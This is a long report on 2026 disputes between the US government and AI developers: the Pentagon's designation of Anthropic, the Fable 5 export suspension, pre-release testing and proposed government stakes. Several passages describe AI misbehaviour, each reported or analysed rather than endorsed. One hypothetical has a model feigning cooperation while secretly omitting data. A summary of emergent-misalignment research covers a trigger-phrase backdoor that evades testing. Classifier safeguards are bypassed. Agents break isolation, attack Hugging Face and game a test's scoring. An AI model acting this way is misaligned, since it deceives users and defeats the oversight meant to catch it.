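In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allow any lawful military use of them. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets it shut a supplier out of military work. A judge in California struck down one version of the designation in August 2026, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

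The dispute is about whether states or companies are ahead in frontier AI, not which country is. The Pentagon depended on companies for its most capable models, so it had to bargain with them over how it could use the models.

### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the facts and sets out those that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous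 warfare". The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons autonomously, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law.

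In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act.

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. It is unclear whether the Act allows this, because telling a factory to deliver its usual product first is different from telling a company to offer a product on terms it has always refused, let alone to retrain a model. The government never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth's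 two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no law authorised this wider ban.

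### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and relies mostly on existing law and Pentagon policy to rule those uses out. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, as Axios reported.

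OpenAI kept some technical control. Its models run in the cloud with its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work on the project. Anthropic had stricter terms but almost no technical control over Claude Gov, since it couldn't see or block the Pentagon's prompts. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He runs a rival company, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but a contract that mostly repeats the law gives the developer little to enforce.

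### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the newer law go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
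| What the government must fear | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the government can do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's purchases and its contractors' work for it |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

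The evidence for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim in the California case because Anthropic can't do this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic has no access to it on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use.

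Officials also didn't act as though they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials were discussing how the government could work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills.

Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert attacks by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She found that Hegseth hadn't properly considered milder measures and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was still free to choose its own AI supplier.

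The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, comparing the needs of a military at war with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

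The final decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

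Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

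The majority's reading seems too broad. Every company that makes a frontier model trains it to refuse some requests, so every one of them "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. The Pentagon would still have to show a significant risk and explain why milder measures wouldn't work, but judges who defer heavily to it on national security are unlikely to reject its explanation often.

The two rulings are consistent on the wording of the laws, since one law requires an adversary and the other doesn't. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought the designation followed from the company's refusal of contract terms. They differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's much wider bans, which did far more to make an example of the company than to protect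 military systems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Unless the court has acted since, Anthropic enters December with Claude excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the federal government. (The June 2026 order that cut off foreign customers from Claude Fable 5 was a separate action.)

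### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

The Pentagon has a better argument than Hegseth's complaints about "corporate virtue-signaling" suggest. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can stop officials who break those laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If he can forbid a lawful use because he thinks it's dangerous, another executive with different politics can forbid something else, and the military would have to follow private rules that voters can't change.

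"Mass surveillance" also has no precise meaning, so in practice an officer trying to respect the limit couldn't be sure Anthropic would agree on where it was. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company for permission when it needed an exception, but that would be a terrible arrangement during a missile attack.

The distrust grew in early 2026, after an Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything. But an official planning the next operation could reasonably wonder whether the company would object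 to it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the risk of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, and filed the only outside brief supporting the government that appears in the D.C. Circuit's docket. Anthropic had many more supporters, including former military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google.

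Anthropic replies that refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is not a veto over that purpose. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons was also partly a warning that the product wasn't safe for that use, which is different from trying to control the military's operations.

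The surveillance limit is more of a political judgement. Claude may be quite good at combining records about millions of people, and Amodei's complaint was largely that the law permits too much. Congress is the proper body to fix that, but a company doesn't have to help with something it considers wrong in the meantime, just as a newspaper doesn't have to print government advertisements it objects to.

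The argument about elected officials shows that the Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms and to leave when Anthropic refused them. It doesn't justify punishing the boot-maker for using Claude, or stopping the housing and veterans' agencies from using it. A defence contractor that has built Claude into something the Pentagon relies on is a harder case, because the Pentagon can't simply switch to another supplier. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why these wouldn't have been enough.

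### Contract terms, usage policies and training

The quarrel was mostly about contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit's decision depended on training.

Contract terms are promises between the parties, such as a clause allowing "all lawful uses". A usage policy is the developer's own list of forbidden uses. It binds customers only because they agree to it, and for Claude Gov that agreement was the only enforcement. If an officer had used Claude Gov to plan a mass surveillance programme, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and probably wouldn't have known.

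Training changes what the model itself will do. A model can refuse a request that the contract allows, or comply with one that the contract forbids. Developers can also add separate software that monitors or blocks requests, as Anthropic does for its commercial models. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see its results. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

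So Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's clause without changing Claude. The government made a similar point in court, arguing that whatever the contract said, Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". If that was the real concern, Amodei's signature wouldn't have removed it. The concern also applies to OpenAI, xAI and every other developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government saw Anthropic as different because officials no longer trusted the company.

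### Whose instructions a model should follow

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to compile files on everyone who attended a protest, using data the government has bought. A Pentagon lawyer says this is legal, the developer forbids it, and no court has ruled on the question.

If the model follows its developer, a private company gains some control over what the government can do. If it follows the government, officials can do things that once needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might have refused. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an obedient model would have no equivalent duty. The model could instead be told to follow the law, but the law is often unclear, and the model would have to rely for most of the facts on the analyst, who could lie.

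Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants the model to behave, generally gives the most weight to Anthropic's instructions, then to those of the businesses that deploy Claude, then to those of its users. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the document may not describe how Claude Gov behaves.

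Whatever order of authority a developer chooses, the model should at least be open about refusing. If Claude tells the analyst that it won't compile the files, the analyst can ask a superior, use another tool or do the work by hand. But if it pretends to cooperate and leaves out half the names, nobody can safely rely on anything else it produces. Such sabotage would be an alignment failure even if the surveillance was wrong.

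The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers both a developer that honestly tells the Pentagon what its model will refuse and one that hides a flaw in its model, so both can now face the same designation. That gives companies a reason to say less about the limits they train into military models, which would make those models harder to test. Henderson's reading would have avoided this problem.

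### Whether removing one limit could damage others

Another possible objection to the Pentagon's demand is that training a model to drop its limits could make it behave worse in unrelated ways. The best-known relevant evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples where the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user.

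The researchers then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how common the problem was.

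The comparison models matter at least as much for the military case. One was trained on the same flawed code, but the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model showed no broad misalignment. Another was trained to comply with harmful requests. It became more willing to help with those requests but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions than the model trained on hidden flaws.

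Betley and colleagues didn't train a military model, so applying their results to one is an inference. But their comparisons suggest the simplest version of the objection is wrong. Training Claude to help a military with lawful targeting looks more like complying with requests, or helping the security class, than like secretly harming the user. The danger would be greater if the training examples also taught the model to deceive people or disregard civilian deaths.

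The study gives the Pentagon another reason for caution, though. The researchers trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and otherwise seemed almost entirely normal. The Pentagon tests models on prompts that resemble their intended uses, and these tests could easily miss such a problem.

None of this would have mattered if Anthropic had only deleted two lines from a contract, because that requires no training. It would matter if the government used the Defense Production Act to order a retrained model. Claude Gov is some evidence that a developer can loosen a model's restrictions without obvious harm, since Anthropic reports only positive feedback from government customers about its performance. But those customers were using it for their work and probably didn't ask what it would do if it ruled the world, which is one of Betley and colleagues'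 test questions. Anthropic could ask both Claude Gov and the commercial Claude the full list of questions without using any secret data.

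## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and government review of new models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models on sale. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended the model for everyone for about 18 days. Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for testing new models before release. The federal government still doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model, but it has shown it can force one off the market.

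Like the Pentagon dispute, this was mainly a contest between the state and companies. Rivalry between countries also played a part, because officials feared that foreign spies would use the model, and Trump feared that heavier testing would slow American companies.

### The abandoned order and its replacement

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and institutions its Mythos model, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws to release widely. By May the White House had drafted an executive order on testing such models. Under the draft, companies could choose to show the government a powerful new model up to 90 days before anyone else received it, according to The Washington Times (2026), but SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the period as at least 90 days.

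Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, while technology executives were travelling to the ceremony. He said he didn't like parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had reportedly spoken to him first. Fortune (2026) says Zuckerberg and Sacks played a key role in the lobbying, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

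Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a shorter review. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order gave officials 60 days to develop these tests and to design a voluntary scheme for developers.

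A company that joins can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". If those partners then get two weeks of early access, the government could have the model about six weeks before the public does. Many reports instead describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often deceived its users, wouldn't be covered if it was bad at hacking.

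The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it leaves officials free to restrict a model under another law, as the Commerce Department soon did.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total before the launch helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. So the government had tested the model before release, as the new order envisaged, but this didn't prevent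 the suspension.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

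The order also covered foreigners in the United States, so blocking access from other countries wouldn't have been enough. An email address and a payment card don't show someone's citizenship or immigration status. Many people also use Claude through another company's software. If a bank in Ohio had built Fable into its programming tools, one of its engineers on a work visa could have used the model without opening an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that automated agents and internal tools could create the same problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, and breaking export rules can be a crime, so it disabled both models for all customers.

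Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### The dispute over the danger

The letter's stated concern was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

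Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny a story that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He also said that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the rules didn't require them to.

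It isn't clear who made the evaluation. Kessler pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the department when asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk. But Lutnick cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that this case failed that test because the weakness was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless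 material. It says the Amazon researchers did little more than this. Every other model it tested, including several older and less capable ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the researchers' report.

Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion and chose the tests itself. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says that government testers later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that's accurate, the government's specialists rated the original safeguards more highly than the shutdown implied.

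Officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a much broader way around the safeguards eventually, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that the Amazon method wouldn't lead to one. A pause of a few days to check would have been reasonable, but 18 days is harder to justify when weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

### How Fable 5 returned

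Mythos 5 became available again first, on 26 June, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could approve its users one organisation at a time, and about 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter restoring access also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again.

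Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks ordinary users' harmless programming requests more often.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. The department can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change", and the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

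None of the published conditions deals with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and Fable went back on sale around the world. The order's focus on foreigners therefore looks more like a way to use export law than a description of the government's concern. The government wanted to stop the release of a model it thought unsafe, and no law let it do so directly.

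### Whether using a model is an export

Export law probably did not give the government that power either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from a specific list of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals, whatever their country or occupation.

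The more basic problem is that using Fable may not involve an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends it a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

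The department could answer that a model's replies do reveal its technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But giving a foreigner in the United States a finished piece of ordinary software isn't an export under this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat the slow copying of a model more strictly.

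A legal technology company sued over the controls on 23 June. The government withdrew them a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The doubts about the law didn't help Anthropic much, because its best public model could have stayed offline for months during a lawsuit, and negotiating was faster.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models while the government was still designing its testing system. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

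OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the models to about 20 organisations that the government had approved. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

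Government testers examined the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

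That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, which made the request hard to refuse. Kessler was franker in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The testing centre that Kessler mentioned is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The centre has since changed its name again to match the administration's preferred term for AI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

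CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI has renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements allow testing before and after release. A developer may also supply a version with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

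CAISI needs a version that won't refuse harmful requests to test whether a model could break into a power company's computers. It also needs the version that the public will use, to test how easily a criminal could get the model's help with such an attack. CAISI runs unclassified tests. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests.

CAISI can't block a release. The Commerce Department describes CAISI's job as testing, guidelines and help with voluntary standards. But a bad test result can now lead to more than a technical discussion, because Kessler's bureau can act on it by sending the company a letter.

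CAISI is also very small for this work. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. If all of that went on specialists costing $300,000 a year each, including overheads, it would employ 50 people. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours on processors equivalent to Nvidia's A100 to search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Even at $1 an hour, repeating that search would use nearly 5% of CAISI's budget.

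FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has proposed a law to make CAISI permanent, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. By comparison, Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for export enforcement. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

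Companies are making up some of the shortfall. Anthropic has promised government testers a "significant compute allocation" and staff to work alongside them. This should improve the tests, because Anthropic's engineers know where its models are weak. But it also makes the testers depend on a company they are supposed to judge, which is a good reason for Congress to fund the work instead.

### The Hugging Face incident and the White House accord

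The next shock came in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to work out how the test was scored.

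The incident made it harder to argue that companies could manage these risks alone. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios. The same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Meta signed it even though Zuckerberg had lobbied against the May order. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due around February 2027.

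Most of these measures don't bind companies:

| Measure | Who must follow it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies | No |
| CAISI testing agreements | Developers that choose to sign | No |
| Export-control letter | The company that receives it | Yes in practice, though its legal basis is doubtful |
| Terms of 30 June | Anthropic | Yes, if the Commerce Department reimposes controls |
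| White House accord | Nobody, legally | No |

So the government can use the only strong power on the list privately, against a single company. Several members of Congress dislike this. Six days after the order, Rep. Sam Liccardo's office questioned this new use of export controls in a published letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. He will probably have more influence once Democrats take control of the House in January.

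### Whether government review helps alignment

Government testing before release can help. CAISI's staff may see versions of a model that outside researchers can't, and unlike the developer's staff, they don't lose money if a launch is late. Review also gives companies a reason to wait. A developer that delays by itself risks losing customers to its rivals, but if every leading developer allows 30 days for testing, none of them falls behind. OpenAI probably lost less from its 13-day delay because Anthropic was under restrictions too. Axios described the extra testing but didn't mention any flaws found, so it is less clear what the delay achieved.

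The reviews so far have mostly focused on misuse, which is only part of the problem. The new classifier made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but it is a separate system that monitors the model, so it didn't make Fable any more likely to stay within its limits.

The Hugging Face attack was much closer to a pure alignment failure, because nobody had asked the agents to attack that company. It also happened during a test inside OpenAI, so a review that starts 30 days before outside partners get a model could easily come too late to prevent a similar attack. China's registration rules have a similar gap. A better American system would cover models that a company uses only internally, and would test how agents behave when they have a chance to break their instructions.

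The Fable order may also have taught companies not to report safety flaws. If a developer's staff find a minor flaw in a new model's safeguards a week before launch and report it, the government might block the model for weeks without explaining why, whereas if they say nothing, there is a good chance that nobody will notice. Outside researchers face a similar choice, because reporting a flaw to help fix it could take a useful tool away from millions of people. A competitor could also send officials an exaggerated report to try to get a rival's product suspended.

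Anthropic has shown little sign so far of becoming more secretive. It set up a programme for researchers to report weaknesses in Fable and promised to tell the government about significant ones. But it made that promise while negotiating to get its models back, and a company that had never had a model suspended might decide to keep quiet about weaknesses.

A common scale for judging these weaknesses would reduce the danger. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The companies shouldn't have the final say on a scale used to decide when their own products come off the market,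 but CAISI could adapt it and publish the score at which the government would act.

Politics made matters worse, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its military contract when the order arrived. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei helped reduce friction by taking a hands-off role in the talks over Fable. OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, received a request rather than an order. Outsiders can't rule out that the government was punishing Anthropic, because it never published its reasons, but the difference could also be due to Fable already being on sale when GPT-5.6 wasn't.

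The suspicion is harmful even if it's wrong. CAISI works best when companies show it everything that might be wrong with a model, and they will be less willing to do that if they think the results could be used against them in an unrelated dispute. On balance, the voluntary testing has probably helped alignment a little, but the June letter set a bad precedent. Congress could let the government keep the power to stop a dangerous release but require it to publish its criteria in advance, explain its decision to the company within a few days and let a court review it. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

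## Proposals for government shares in AI companies

The US government has taken shares, or rights to buy them, in dozens of companies since 2025, including the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI has offered it shares, and President Trump has said he might take a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December 2026 the government had announced no deal with either company, and a Senate bill to take half of every large AI company had not become law. These proposals would affect the balance between the state and companies, but wouldn't by themselves change which country is ahead in AI.

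### The Intel stake

In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million new shares, 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. According to Intel, the government paid with money it had already promised. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the money "was already committed under the Biden administration" and that the government would now get shares in return, as reported in Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

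The Intel shares give the government very little control. It has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but it can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant therefore mainly discourages Intel from selling its factories.

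The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion by late October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Even the lower figure is more than four times what the government paid. But the stake lost a third of its value within weeks, and one successful investment is weak evidence that others would succeed.

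The same report counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants since Trump returned to office, costing around $30 billion in total. They include 14 in chips, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing. Analysts told the Journal that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority, and Intel warned investors that a court or Congress could find its deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained that Washington had many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer" to manage what they bought.

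### The proposals for AI companies

| | OpenAI's idea | Sanders's bill | Trump's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5% of each leading AI company | 50% of AI companies with at least $200m in annual AI sales | No figure |
| How the government would get it | Companies donate shares | One-time tax paid in shares | Intel mentioned as a model |
| Votes | Not reported | Yes | Not discussed |
| Status, early December 2026 | Early talks reported in July | Published 18 June, not law | No decision |

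*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing a government stake in OpenAI with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year by the time the talks became public. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could then pay dividends to American households. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI executives had suggested 5%, that the talks were at an early stage, and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

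Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give the US government 5% of their shares as well, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

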